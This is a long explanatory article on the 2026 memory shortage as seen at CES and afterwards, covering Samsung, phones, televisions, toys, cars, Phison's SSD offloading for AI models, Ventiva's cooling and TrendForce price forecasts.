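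In December, Sascha Krohn of Asus, which makes the ROG Xbox Ally handhelds with Microsoft, had predicted higher prices for everything with memory in it. MSI seems to have said nothing at the show about how the shortage would affect its Claw handhelds, but it later blamed memory and storage costs for the $1,799 price of a new 32GB model.

In November, Valve announced the Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, without giving a price. It said soon afterwards that the machine was hard to price because "memory prices are going up like right as we speak", The Verge reported. During CES, Valve still planned to start selling it in early 2026, but in February the company said it would have to reconsider both the date and the price.

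## Phones, televisions, cars and toys at the show

Samsung both sells and buys memory. At CES, Sangyeun Cho, from its American chip business, said customers were screaming for supply, while the executives in charge of its phones and televisions warned that the shortage might make their products more expensive.

Wonjin Lee, Samsung's president and head of global marketing, told Bloomberg at the show that "prices are going up even as we speak". He said the company didn't want to burden consumers but would reach a point where it had to "actually consider repricing our products". Ahn and Lee's *Samsung warns of price hikes as rising memory costs affect all* is dated 7 January, while PYMNTS's *Samsung Warns of Widespread Chip Shortages* dates the interview to Tuesday, 6 January. The time difference with Asia probably explains the discrepancy.

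TM Roh, Samsung's co-chief executive, runs its phone, television and appliance businesses. In his best-known remark, he told Reuters before the show, "As this situation is unprecedented, no company is immune to its impact". He called some impact from memory prices "inevitable" and did not rule out charging more. Reuters published the interview on 5 January. A photo caption in China Daily's reprint, *Samsung to double AI mobile devices to 800m units this year* (2026), gives the interview's date as 23 December and its location as Samsung's headquarters in Suwon, South Korea.

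Roh gave a similar warning in Las Vegas on 5 January. He told a press conference that memory prices worried him more than any other business condition Samsung faced that year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Soaring Memory Prices* (2026). He expected higher component costs to affect both the number of devices sold and their prices. A day earlier, he had hosted Samsung's stage event at the Wynn hotel, which focused on AI under the slogan "Your Companion to AI Living" (Samsung, 2026). The analyst Avi Greengart noticed a similar contrast between the show floor and the private suites, but Roh gave both messages in public.

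### How Samsung could gain and lose at once

Samsung's phone division buys DRAM and flash from Samsung's memory division under supply contracts that reflect the steep rise in market prices, according to 박 (2026) in *메모리 가격 급등, 애플·삼성·테슬라·LG전자까지 '압박'*. Belonging to a company that makes the chips therefore doesn't protect the phone division from the price increases.

Suppose the memory for one phone costs Samsung $20 to make, and its market price rises from $40 to $100. The phone division now pays the memory division $60 more, so Samsung as a whole earns the same on that phone as before. But if the phone division used to make $50 on each phone, it now loses $10, and Samsung would earn $10 more by selling the chips to another company for $100 than by building the phone. Samsung therefore has a reason to raise the phone's price or make fewer phones, even though the memory costs it no more to make.

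Samsung still gained much more from the shortage than it lost, because it sells a lot of memory to other companies. Chips made up about four-fifths of its operating profit in the last quarter of 2025. When Samsung presented those results on 29 January, its phone and display businesses warned of a "challenging year". Cho Seung, an executive in the phone division, promised to "drive resource efficiencies to minimize the risk of profit erosion", according to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News.

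Bloomberg considered Samsung better placed than competitors that can't make their own memory. That is probably true of the company as a whole, but less obviously true of its phone division. During the show, the Australian trade site ChannelNews reported that Samsung's own divisions were struggling to get enough memory for Galaxy phones. In December, *TM Roh to take rare CES meeting for securing Galaxy S26 RAM* (Farooqui, 2025) had relayed an unconfirmed claim that Roh would meet Micron, an increasingly important supplier to the phone division, in Las Vegas to secure DRAM for Samsung's next flagship phone. The claim is plausible, since a phone division that pays market prices has good reason to buy from its parent's competitor too.

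The split inside Samsung lasted all year. In July Lee Chung, the head of its screen-making subsidiary, told reporters he wished chipmakers would lower their prices, according to 박 and 황 (2026) in *반도체 좀 싸게 줬으면"...디스플레이 업계 CEO 하소연*. His customers were pressing him for cheaper screens because they were paying so much for memory. At the end of October, Samsung's chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, used the company's anniversary to warn staff against complacency after record results. In his message for the same anniversary, Roh asked his staff to cut costs to cope with expensive components, according to 김 (2026) in *전영현 “호황일수록 겸손” vs 노태문 “원가 파고 넘자”…창립 57주년 메시지*.

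### Phones

Samsung had mostly avoided raising the prices of its flagship phones since 2023. The Asia Business Daily reports that Samsung raised only the Ultra model's price for the S24 series and froze all prices for the S25. When Roh spoke in Las Vegas, Samsung had not settled the price of the S26, due in February. People in the industry doubted that it could hold prices for another year.

The newspaper illustrated the pressure with the price of a 16GB DDR5 module for PCs, which had risen in Korean shops from 62,000 won in February 2025 to over 300,000 won in January 2026. This example overstates the problem for phones, because Samsung's phone division buys LPDDR under contract, and contract prices had risen more slowly than shop prices for PC modules.

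IDC's estimates of parts costs suggest that makers of expensive phones can absorb higher memory prices more easily than makers of mid-range phones. A mid-range phone might have $200 worth of parts and sell for $300. If memory makes up 15–20% of the parts cost, a doubling of memory prices adds $30 to $40, or 10–13% of the selling price. An expensive phone might have $500 worth of parts, with memory making up 10–15% of that, and sell for $1,100. The same doubling adds $50 to $75, or 5–7% of the selling price.

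Counterpoint expected the average phone to sell for 6.9% more in 2026 than in 2025, which was within the 6–8% increase in IDC's pessimistic scenario from December.

Samsung's plans for AI made it harder to save memory. Roh wanted to double the number of mobile devices with Galaxy AI features to 800 million in 2026. Many of these features can run in a data centre, but those that run on the phone need DRAM. A language model with three billion four-bit parameters, for example, takes up about 1.5GB, an eighth of the memory in a 12GB phone.

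Wonjin Lee nevertheless thought AI would help sales, because people would upgrade their phones to use it. He told Bloomberg that Samsung was more optimistic about 2026 than it had been about 2025. He and Roh could both be right if some people buy an expensive new phone for its AI while others keep their old one because of higher prices.

Honor, Motorola and TCL also took part in CES, which TechInsights called a significant return for smartphones after years of less focus on them. None seems to have discussed memory as openly as Samsung did. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors on 29 January that memory prices had risen considerably and that Apple was looking at a range of options.

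### Televisions

A smart television uses DRAM to run its menus and streaming apps and to hold each picture while the processor sharpens or enlarges it. It stores its software in flash memory. It needs much less memory than a good laptop, but many televisions sell for very little profit. ChannelNews reported that the research firm Omdia had found that DRAM prices for television components had doubled in six months, and that more increases were likely as manufacturers renegotiated their contracts.

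As with laptops, the extra cost matters less for an expensive set, so television makers had a reason to concentrate on premium models.

LG Electronics, one of Samsung's main competitors in televisions, said little in Las Vegas about the memory shortage. Its chief executive, Lyu Jae-cheol, briefed Korean reporters there on 7 January. LG's summary (2026) lists priorities including smart homes, robotics and cooling systems for AI data centres, but not memory. Selling cooling systems could let LG profit from the data centres that were making its televisions more expensive to build, though on a far smaller scale than Samsung.

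LG was more direct with investors at the end of the month. Park Sang-ho, a finance executive in its television and PC division, said some cost increases were unavoidable and that pressure to raise the prices of products with a lot of memory was growing. LG was signing preliminary supply agreements, finding additional suppliers and buying some parts early. Park said it planned to cut other costs and sell more premium products before passing the increase on to customers.

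When LG launched its 2026 OLED televisions in South Korea, several cost less than the models they replaced, according to The Investor. Chinese manufacturers were selling large mini-LED sets for less, and LG wanted to narrow the gap. The cheapest 65-inch model still cost 3.29 million won ($2,193), so memory was probably a small enough part of the cost that competition affected prices more.

The Korean branch of TCL, a Chinese brand known for low prices, instead announced a price increase, reportedly of about 5%, on all its televisions from 1 August 2026. 이 (2026) in *TCL코리아, 메모리 대란에 TV·냉장고·세탁기 가격 내달 인상* attributes the increase to the cost of memory and other parts. By October, Omdia was forecasting that shipments of televisions costing $1,000 or more would grow by 9.3%, while total shipments would fall by 1.0%. 김 (2026) in *TV 시장 역성장 속 프리미엄만 9.3%↑…메모리값이 가른 '양극화'* explains that memory costs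 had made cheap sets less profitable, so manufacturers were putting more effort into expensive ones.

### The robot dog that could not sing

Michal Siwinski of Arteris, a company that designs the connections inside chips, told AFP that device makers were responding to the shortage by paying extra for memory, redesigning their products or leaving out some features. He gave the example of a robot dog that could still do simple tricks but had too little memory to "bark a serenade".

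A simple toy that plays recorded sounds usually needs no separate DRAM, because its control chip has a small amount of memory built in. A minute of compressed music takes up about a megabyte, which is trivial even during a shortage. But a toy dog that makes up a song or holds a conversation with a child needs an AI model. The toy maker then has to fit enough DRAM to run the model, or connect the toy to a data centre and pay for every conversation.

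Greengart, the analyst at Techsponential, warned that a product with too little memory might perform badly, while one with expensive components might be priced too high. He had heard in the suites that companies would modify their products to keep prices down. In a shorter version of the AFP report, he says they would sacrifice features. That is a stronger claim, since "modifications" could also mean more efficient software, which Larry O'Connor of Other World Computing welcomed in the same report.

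AFP's report opened with "devices from toys to cars" but quoted no toy maker or carmaker. Siwinski sells technology to chip designers, Greengart is an analyst, and the other interviewees worked for Samsung's chip business, Infineon and Other World Computing. They were well placed to hear about manufacturers' plans, but none could say what a particular toy or car would lose.

After the show, on 25 March, Nex's chief executive, David Lee, announced that the price of the Nex Playground, a console that children control by moving their bodies, would rise by about $50 in April. It was the second increase in less than two years, according to Kotaku's *RAM Crisis Is Forcing Super-Popular Kids Console To Raise Prices Again*. Nex told customers in a letter that, over the previous six months, costs had risen most notably for DDR memory and eMMC, a form of flash storage common in cheap devices.

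Nex raised the price by about 20%, to $299, but left the price of Play Pass, its game subscription, unchanged. The company evidently didn't think subscriptions could cover the whole increase in its costs. Of Siwinski's three responses, it chose to pay more and pass at least some of the cost on to its customers.

### Which parts of a car use DRAM

Two systems do most of a car's computing. The cockpit system runs the displays, navigation, entertainment and voice assistant. The advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) combines camera images with data from radar and other sensors to keep the car in its lane or brake for a pedestrian. Both systems need DRAM because they handle large amounts of data quickly. The small chips that control window motors and door locks don't need DRAM.

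In December 2025, Bouchaud and S, analysts at S&P Global Mobility, estimated that a basic car might contain less than $10 worth of DRAM, and that the average for the smallest class of car was about $24. For advanced cars they gave both "over $100" and "north of $150", so these figures are better read as rough guides. They expected DRAM prices in new contracts to rise by 70–100% in 2026.

At that rate, memory would cost another $17 to $24 for the average small car, and another $105 to $150 for a premium car with $150 of memory. These increases are much less than 1% of the price of most new cars. S&P therefore expected carmakers to absorb them, as they had absorbed larger costs from American tariffs, and did not expect them to cut production because of it.

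For carmakers, running out of chips is a much bigger problem than paying more for them. In 2021, the industry lost production of more than 10 million cars to shortages of cheap control chips and other parts. S&P expected the DRAM shortage to be less severe, and thought carmakers could get the memory they needed in 2026 and 2027 if they matched what other industries paid. But it warned that panic buying might interrupt production at some factories.

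### Why 2028 looked worse

Many cars still use DDR4 or its low-power equivalent, LPDDR4, which the big memory makers were phasing out. The makers had said that the end of production applied to consumer products, and S&P estimated that they would keep supplying carmakers until the end of 2027. After that, S&P expected supplies to run out quickly, whatever carmakers offered to pay.

Most cars planned for production in 2028 had cockpit and driver-assistance systems that depended on the older memory. S&P found it in all of the top ten cockpit designs for that year and eight of the top ten driver-assistance designs.

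A carmaker can replace an LPDDR4 chip with an LPDDR5 one only if the processor supports the newer memory, which uses different voltages and signals. Otherwise, the supplier has to choose a new processor, design a new circuit board around it and adapt the software. Engineers then test the system in heat, cold and vibration, and for driver assistance they also check that the car still brakes and steers safely. S&P considered two years enough for this work, but only if processor makers, parts suppliers and carmakers started soon.

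S&P Global (2026) wrote in a May update that carmakers that had switched early to processors supporting LPDDR5 were less exposed to the shortage, even if their cars used just as much memory. Carmakers may have chosen their processors long before the shortage. By January, the price of automotive LPDDR4 had risen about 70% in a year, the bottom of the range of increases S&P had forecast for new contracts in 2026.

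The December warning about 2028 now looks too sweeping. Counterpoint Research later found that the three main suppliers disagreed about how long to keep making older memory for cars, and that Micron was expanding its capacity for it. Micron had also signed long-term agreements with Ford, General Motors and several large parts suppliers. Carmakers with such agreements may have more time to redesign their systems than S&P expected, but they could become very dependent on Micron.

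### Why carmakers can't easily remove features

Siwinski's third option is harder for carmakers than for toy makers. According to S&P's May update, European rules require many driver-assistance features and safety ratings reward others, so removing them could make a car illegal to sell or less attractive. In the cockpit, large displays, advanced graphics and AI assistants use the most DRAM, and brands often advertise these features.

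Carmakers advertised these features in Las Vegas. Sony Honda Mobility showed its Afeela 1, with gaming and AI personalisation, and other exhibitors presented screens as wide as the dashboard. S&P Global's round-up of cars at CES 2026 covers these products, robotaxis and voice assistants in detail without mentioning the memory shortage, although S&P had published its warning only weeks before.

S&P thought carmakers would be more likely to change which cars they built. The memory in a $150 premium system would be enough for about six average small cars, if both use memory at the same price per gigabyte. But premium cars earn more profit, so a carmaker short of memory may prefer to build those and make fewer cheap ones. Buyers of cheap cars could then lose out even though their cars need the least memory.

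### What carmakers said outside Las Vegas

Several Chinese carmakers discussed the shortage in early January, though not at the show. Lei Jun, chairman of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, said in a livestream that memory costs were rising every quarter and adding thousands of yuan to the cost of each new SU7 electric car, according to Gasgoo's *Is the Auto Chip Shortage Coming Again?* (2026).

At about seven yuan to the dollar, even 2,000 yuan is nearly $290, almost twice the largest increase implied by S&P's $150 figure for a premium car. Lei may have been counting flash storage as well as DRAM, and S&P lists Chinese electric-car start-ups among the companies whose cars contain the most memory. He also had a reason to prepare customers for a higher price.

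William Li, the founder of Nio, called memory the industry's heaviest cost burden of the year and advised people to buy a car "sooner rather than later". Nio stood to benefit from that advice, as Lenovo did from its advice to order PCs early. A supply-chain executive at Li Auto warned that carmakers might receive less than half the memory chips they needed in 2026.

The Li Auto executive's forecast contradicts S&P's view that carmakers willing to pay would get their chips. S&P still held that view in May, when it reported that supply was available at higher prices. The forecast was therefore probably too gloomy, at least for the first months of the year, but a carmaker that couldn't afford those prices might have faced a shortage much like the one the executive described.

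Gasgoo reported that Nio had already dropped two features from the ES8's rear entertainment system in late 2025 because of a chip shortage. This is close to what Siwinski described, although Gasgoo doesn't specify that the missing chips were memory. The Drive (2026) reported that Ford's finance chief, Sherry House, took a question about memory supply at an investor conference in February. Elon Musk expected memory to limit Tesla's growth, but only in three or four years.

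### Power chips

Carmakers also had reason to worry, because Infineon's Jochen Hanebeck warned at CES that power chips, which electric cars need to run their motors, might run short next. He told AFP that these chips have "nothing to do" with DRAM.

Hanebeck's prediction came true within a month. On 5 February, Infineon told customers that the rapid construction of AI data centres had caused shortages of some of its products and that it would raise some prices from April, according to TrendForce's *Infineon to Lift Prices Starting April 2026 Amid AI-Driven Power IC Tightness* (2026). The company also blamed raw material costs and said it needed to invest in more factory capacity.

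## Ways to use less memory that were offered at the show

Nobody in Las Vegas could produce many more chips in 2026, so some companies offered ways to get by with fewer. Micron wanted customers to order fewer memory sizes, and AMD expected gamers to change their processors and keep the memory they had. The heads of Phison and Ventiva, a maker of fanless cooling, described a more ambitious plan in Wired's *The Daring Attempt to End the Memory Shortage Crisis*. They wanted to run more AI on PCs so that people would depend less on the data centres that were using up the memory.

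### How aiDAPTIV+ works

Phison's aiDAPTIV+ combines an SSD, special firmware and software. It lets a PC run an AI model too big for its DRAM by keeping part of the model on the SSD. Phison introduced it for businesses in mid-2024 and showed it on ordinary laptops at CES 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Phison demos 10X faster AI inference on consumer PCs*.

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets during training. To write each token (a word or part of a word), the computer runs the text through many layers of calculations with these weights. It normally keeps all the weights in fast memory.

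Phison's main example was gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Most of its weights belong to groups called experts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes 36 layers with 128 experts each. The model uses four experts per layer for each token, so only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters are active.

Phison hasn't published its method in detail, according to Borecraft's *Phison ran a 20B model on a phone SoC*, but systems of this kind generally work the same way. The software first loads the weights that every token needs into DRAM and leaves most of the experts on the SSD. In each layer, a small part of the model called the router picks which experts to use. The computer uses any that are already in DRAM and reads the others from the SSD. When DRAM is full, the software deletes an expert it probably won't need soon, which is safe because the SSD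 still has a copy.

### Where the 96GB comes from

Phison claims that a laptop with 32GB of DRAM can run a model of this size, which would normally need about 96GB.

The weights' size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4.25 bits each, 116.8 billion parameters would take up 62 billion bytes. The actual file is about 65 billion bytes because OpenAI used 4.25 bits only for the experts. Memory makers count a gigabyte as 1.07 billion bytes, so the weights fill 60.8GB of DRAM.

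The computer also has to store the KV cache, its intermediate results for the conversation so far. GitLab's *Deploy GPT OSS 120B with vLLM*, a guide to running the model on a server, allows about 36KB per token for the cache and 2GB for the software. A conversation of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, adds 1.1GB. The total is almost exactly 64GB, which leaves no room for Windows on a 64GB laptop.

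The next common size after 64GB is 96GB, which is probably where Phison got its figure. About 70GB would be enough to run the model, Windows and a few small programs. But the comparison is reasonable for someone buying a laptop, since manufacturers offer few sizes between 64GB and 96GB.

### How fast could it write?

An SSD is much slower than DRAM. Jarred Walton, who works on marketing for aiDAPTIV+, wrote in the comments under the Tom's Hardware article that a fast SSD reaches 7–10GB per second. Tokenfeed's *Memory bandwidth is the law* gives about 256GB per second for the memory in two small AI computers and about 600GB per second for a MacBook Pro. By these figures, DRAM is roughly 25 to 85 times faster.

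Each expert in gpt-oss-120b takes up about 13MB. The model uses four experts in each of its 36 layers, so every token requires 144 experts, or 1.9GB. If the computer had to read them all from the SSD, it could generate only four or five tokens a second.

A 32GB laptop might have 20GB free for experts, enough for a third of them. If the model used all its experts equally often, the SSD would have to supply two-thirds of the expert data needed for each token, about 1.3GB. The table compares these estimates with speeds for computers that hold the whole model in DRAM. Those speeds come from AMD's *How To Run OpenAI’s GPT-OSS 20B and 120B Models* and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article on the AI site Hugging Face.

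| Where the experts are | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| All on the SSD (estimate) | 4–5 |
| One-third in DRAM, the rest on the SSD (estimate) | 6–8 |
| All in DRAM, AMD PC with 128GB | up to 30 |
| All in DRAM, Apple M4 Max | 40–60 |

Six to eight tokens a second is about as fast as most people read, so it would be fast enough for a short answer. It would be slow for harder problems, because models like this one reason at length before they answer. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. At seven tokens a second, 20,000 tokens would take about 48 minutes.

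The estimates leave out the time for calculations, but they may also be too low, because models use some experts more often than others. *FlashMoE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a similar system, built with an ordinary SK Hynix SSD, that tried to take advantage of this. The researchers' PC took about 3 milliseconds to load an expert and only 0.16 milliseconds to use it, so loading took up over 70% of the time it spent writing. They trained a small program to predict which experts to keep. One model ran 22% faster with this program than with the simple rule of deleting the expert that had gone unused for longest, and another ran 7% faster.

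Keeping weights on an SSD works much less well for models without experts. A model of this kind with 70 billion parameters uses about 40GB of weights for every token, so if all the weights were on the SSD, each token would take four seconds or more.

*I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine* describes a hobbyist's more extreme attempt with free software and an older SSD. The model ran in only 8.3GB of DRAM, but each token took almost 23 seconds, so a 100-word answer would take about 50 minutes. A large model can fit on a small PC without Phison's hardware, so Phison has to justify its product's price with faster speeds.

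### Saving the conversation

The speeds Phison advertised were mostly for a different function. When a conversation outgrows the memory available for it, the computer normally discards the oldest part of the KV cache and has to recalculate it if the model needs it again. With aiDAPTIV+, the computer writes that part to the SSD and reads it back later.

Phison published these results for the time from asking a question to seeing the first token of the answer:

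| Demonstration at CES | Without aiDAPTIV+ | With aiDAPTIV+ |
|---|---|---|
| Intel laptop, questions about meeting notes | about 40 seconds | under 1 second |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | about 40 seconds | about 9 seconds |
| AMD Strix Halo | 36 seconds | about 6 seconds |

These gains are plausible. The meeting notes were about 15,000 tokens long, so at gpt-oss-120b's 36KB per token, their cache would be about 0.55GB. A fast SSD can read that in less than a tenth of a second.

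But the computer can only reload text it has already processed. In the Nvidia demonstration, Phison had filled the cache beforehand. Someone who opens a long document for the first time would still have to wait while the computer processes it.

The Nvidia demonstration used a model with eight billion parameters, which needs at most about 16GB, on a computer with 128GB, so it also didn't test whether a large model could run in little memory. Phison did show gpt-oss-120b on two Intel laptops with 32GB, but its account of the show doesn't give their writing speed.

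Phison's chief executive, Pua Khein-Seng, said that people would accept a wait of two seconds, but that after ten "users will think it's garbage", according to TechRadar's *‘In AI models, the real bottleneck isn’t computing power — it’s memory’*. The Nvidia computer's nine seconds was just within that limit.

All these results come from Phison, which gave SSDs to attendees of its AI event in Las Vegas so they could run their own tests. In June, after Phison and Intel showed a 26-billion-parameter model running on a 16GB PC at Computex, Particle.news' *Phison and Intel Unveil aiDAPTIV to Run 26B Models on 16GB PCs* still listed independent benchmarks among the things that would decide aiDAPTIV's success.

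Reading experts from an SSD also uses more energy than reading them from ordinary server memory. In *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025), Kyung, Yun and Ahn simulated servers and found that it took 2.1 to 3.6 times as much energy per token. The difference may be smaller on new drives, because the study assumed about 102 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to read each bit from flash, while Phison's figures for its fastest consumer SSD work out at no more than 67.

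Phison says aiDAPTIV+ reduces power consumption. That may be true when a laptop reloads a saved conversation, because the processor does less work, but a long new answer could drain the battery faster.

### Flash was scarce too

Phison's idea replaces one scarce chip with another, which is its biggest problem as a remedy for the shortage. Pua himself warned in November 2025 that flash prices had doubled in six months, according to a headline listed in Borecraft's *Phison revenue growth and NAND flash projections for 2026*.

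The special SSDs also need far more flash than their capacity suggests. Walton wrote that Phison's 320GB model contains 2TB of flash, about as much as four of the 512GB SSDs in basic laptops. Phison stores one bit in each cell instead of three and keeps a large reserve so the drive can survive constant rewriting. A cell then lasts about 60,000 writes instead of about 5,000.

The heavy rewriting comes mainly from training, which aiDAPTIV+ also supports. Walton measured up to 11TB of writes an hour while training a model. Running a model causes the SSD much less wear because the weights don't change, although saving conversations still causes some. So a cheaper drive might be enough for most laptops. For the Nvidia and AMD demonstrations, Phison used a hybrid drive with ordinary storage and a smaller, more durable section for the cache.

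Walton expected demand for storage of all kinds to exceed supply by 15–20% in 2026, and doubted there would be enough SSDs even for companies like Dell, HP and Lenovo. DIGITIMES reported that Phison had partnered with at least five PC brands and planned "strategic supply" support to meet their storage needs. The promise of SSDs may have attracted some of these brands as much as the AI software did.

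### Could a laptop manage with 16GB?

Pua told Wired that manufacturers could reduce a laptop's DRAM from 32GB to 16GB without making the laptop less capable. This could be true for some AI tasks, such as asking repeated questions about the same long document, if the program supports aiDAPTIV+. It could also be true for a model with many experts, if the user doesn't mind slower answers.

For most other work, 16GB of DRAM and a fast SSD can't replace 32GB of DRAM. An SSD is fastest when it reads large blocks, such as a 13MB expert, but a game or a photo editor often needs many small pieces of data from different places. Phison's new E37T drive can read up to 14.7GB per second, but only 135MB per second, less than a hundredth as much, when it handles one request at a time.

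Windows already moves inactive data from DRAM to the SSD when memory runs low. This keeps programs open, but they can become very slow when the computer needs the data again. People who never fill 16GB would lose nothing with the smaller memory, even without Phison's product.

Few laptop buyers run large AI models on their own computers, and Dell had found that people didn't choose a PC for its AI. KitGuru's reporter, who visited Phison at the show, thought its aiDAPTIV+ technology made "a lot of sense on paper" but needed more work (*Phison expands aiDAPTIV+ at CES 2026*).

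During the year, Phison also ran a model with about 20 billion parameters on a phone processor, again without publishing the speed. Nextorage, which sells storage products, planned to launch an external aiDAPTIV+ device in Japan by the end of 2026, according to *Nextorage announces aiDAPTIV Station to run large AI models on 32GB RAM*. The device connects through USB-C, which could make it slower than an SSD inside the PC.

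### Ventiva's cooling without fans

Ventiva's cooling device electrically charges air molecules and moves them with an electric field. These molecules push the surrounding air along, so the laptop doesn't need a fan. At CES, Ventiva and the Taiwanese laptop manufacturer Compal showed a design less than 16mm thick with a 28-watt processor. They said it freed as much as 7,200 square millimetres on the main circuit board, about the area of a square with 8.5cm sides.

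Ventiva's chief executive, Carl Schlachte, told Wired that laptop makers could use the space for more DRAM close to the processor, where short connections help it run fast. This would remove one obstacle to high-memory laptops, but the added DRAM would require more of the chips that manufacturers were short of.

Manufacturers could also use the space for plug-in modules instead of soldered memory, so that people could buy a laptop with 16GB and add more when prices fell. Ventiva's announcements at the show mention additional memory but not plug-in modules.

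The technology was also at an early stage. Just before CES, Tom's Hardware's *Fan-less cooling solution for laptops up to 40W launched* reported that the cooling would start with processors of up to 25 watts and might reach 40 watts by 2027. The Compal laptop was a reference design, which other manufacturers could evaluate and adapt. In June, Ventiva and Asus agreed to explore using the cooling in future mini-PCs, according to StorageNewsletter's *Computex 2026* (2026).

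Ventiva was also offering its cooling to data centres. In a separate announcement at CES, the company said the cooling could save up to 5% of a server's power. If this helped operators run more servers, it could increase demand for memory.

### Would AI on PCs bring the memory makers back?

Phison and Ventiva argued that moving AI to PCs could eventually end the shortage. If people and companies wanted PCs that could run AI, PC makers would order more memory, and memory makers would have a reason to devote more of their production to PCs. Schlachte pointed out that HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, and doubted that relying on it made economic sense "for the long haul". He expected banks such as Goldman Sachs to be early buyers of these PCs because they don't want to send confidential data to the cloud.

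The argument has some force over several years. Steady demand from businesses could make memory makers less afraid of building fabs that end up idle, and could give them other customers if spending on data centres dropped.

More orders from PC makers would mainly have pushed memory prices up further rather than ended the shortage sooner. PC memory was already very profitable in January 2026, but memory makers lacked factory capacity. After asking economists and memory experts, IEEE Spectrum concluded that supply would take years to catch up unless the AI industry collapsed. A spokesperson for one small PC maker told Wired, "We're waiting for the AI bubble to pop."

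Ventiva wants laptops to have more DRAM, while Phison wants them to manage with less. If Phison succeeds, more memory would be available to other buyers, but memory makers would have less reason to return to the PC market.

Moving AI to PCs might increase the total amount of memory the world needs, because a data centre can share its memory among many people. In GitLab's example, one server processor with 80GB of HBM runs gpt-oss-120b for about ten users at once. HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so that 80GB is equivalent to 240GB of DRAM, or about 24GB per user. However, a laptop upgraded from 16GB to 32GB to run the same model with Phison's SSD needs only 16GB of extra DRAM.

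The laptop needs less extra memory than one place on the server, but its owner may use AI for only a few minutes an hour, and the extra memory does little for AI the rest of the time. The server can handle other people's requests in the meantime. If ten people take turns in each of its ten places, it needs only 2.4GB per person. The data centre uses less memory than the laptops once each place serves more than one and a half people on average. Without Phison's SSD, the PC would compare far worse, because a 96GB laptop needs 80GB more than a basic one.

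This rough estimate leaves out the server's other memory and the laptop's flash. It suggests that running AI on PCs would save memory mainly for people who use it almost constantly or can manage with a small model. People may still have other good reasons to run AI on a PC, such as privacy or avoiding a subscription fee.

### Tighter code

Larry O'Connor, the founder of Other World Computing, told AFP that the shortage was already making engineers write "tighter code", which does the same job with less memory. He welcomed this and said software had become "very bloated over the last 20 years", according to The Star. His company sells memory and storage upgrades, so he had little commercial reason to want smaller programs.

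Some software could use much less memory. Many chat and office programs, for example, include their own copy of a web browser's engine. This lets a developer write one program for several kinds of computer, but each copy takes up memory. If someone keeps five such programs open and each uses 600MB, halving their memory use would save 1.5GB.

A saving of that size could make a 16GB laptop run better, but it wouldn't let the manufacturer install less memory. Laptop makers choose the amount of DRAM to suit everything their customers might run, and those programs come from thousands of companies. Each company has to find the waste, rewrite the code and test it, and many would rather spend the time on new features. Substantial savings across a whole PC would probably take years.

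A company that makes a television or a toy controls nearly all the software on it, so it can benefit sooner. If a television's software needs 2.2GB of memory, the manufacturer has to buy the next size up from 2GB. If its engineers save 300MB, the next model can use 2GB. They may be able to do that in months, although a device already in production would need new tests.

Some of the largest savings come from storing an AI model's parameters in fewer bits. If gpt-oss-120b used 16 bits for every parameter, they would take up about 234 billion bytes instead of 65 billion. OpenAI trained the model to work with fewer bits, so people who download it get the saving automatically.

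Users can also choose a smaller model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a computer with 16GB of memory and needs no special SSD. It solved 60.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 62.4% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. The gap was wider on a test of difficult science questions, where the smaller model scored 71.5% and the larger one 80.1%.

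## January to December 2026: what happened to prices, products and forecasts

Memory prices rose much faster after CES than most people there had expected. At the time of the show, TrendForce was forecasting that contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), published on 2 February, raised that to 90–95%. The actual increase was 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

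TrendForce expected the price of PC memory to more than double in the quarter, a steeper rise than average. PC makers were partly responsible. They shipped more computers at the end of 2025 than analysts had expected, after Lenovo and others had urged customers to order early, and then had to replace the memory they had used. Memory inventories shrank even at the largest PC makers, which had agreed their supplies in advance.

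The table gives TrendForce's figures for the year. The second-quarter figures come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), the third-quarter figures from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and the last DRAM figure from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). All are forecasts except the first DRAM figure, which is a final result.

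| 2026 | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash | DRAM price (Q4 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +93–98% | +55–60% | 193–198 |
| Second quarter | +58–63% | +70–75% | 305–323 |
| Third quarter | +13–18% | +10–15% | 345–381 |
| Fourth quarter | +10–15% | +8–13% | 379–438 |

If these forecasts were right, memory that cost a large buyer $100 in late 2025 cost about $380 to $440 a year later. Counting the earlier autumn increase of 45–50%, that is 5.5 to 6.6 times the price in the third quarter of 2025.

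Revenue figures support the second-quarter forecast. DRAM makers took in $154.73 billion that quarter, 59.5% more than in the first, while shipping only slightly more memory, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*.

Some reports gave much larger increases. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a brief from October, gives increases of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the second, third and fourth quarters, which would triple the price in nine months instead of roughly doubling it. It attributes these figures to TrendForce, but they came from press reports passed on by TrendForce's news service, which works separately from the research team that surveys prices.

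The 20% may reflect Samsung's prices. In early December, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) relayed a Korean report of such an increase, led by HBM and server memory. This fits the survey, which forecast a rise of 15–20% for HBM and less for everything else.

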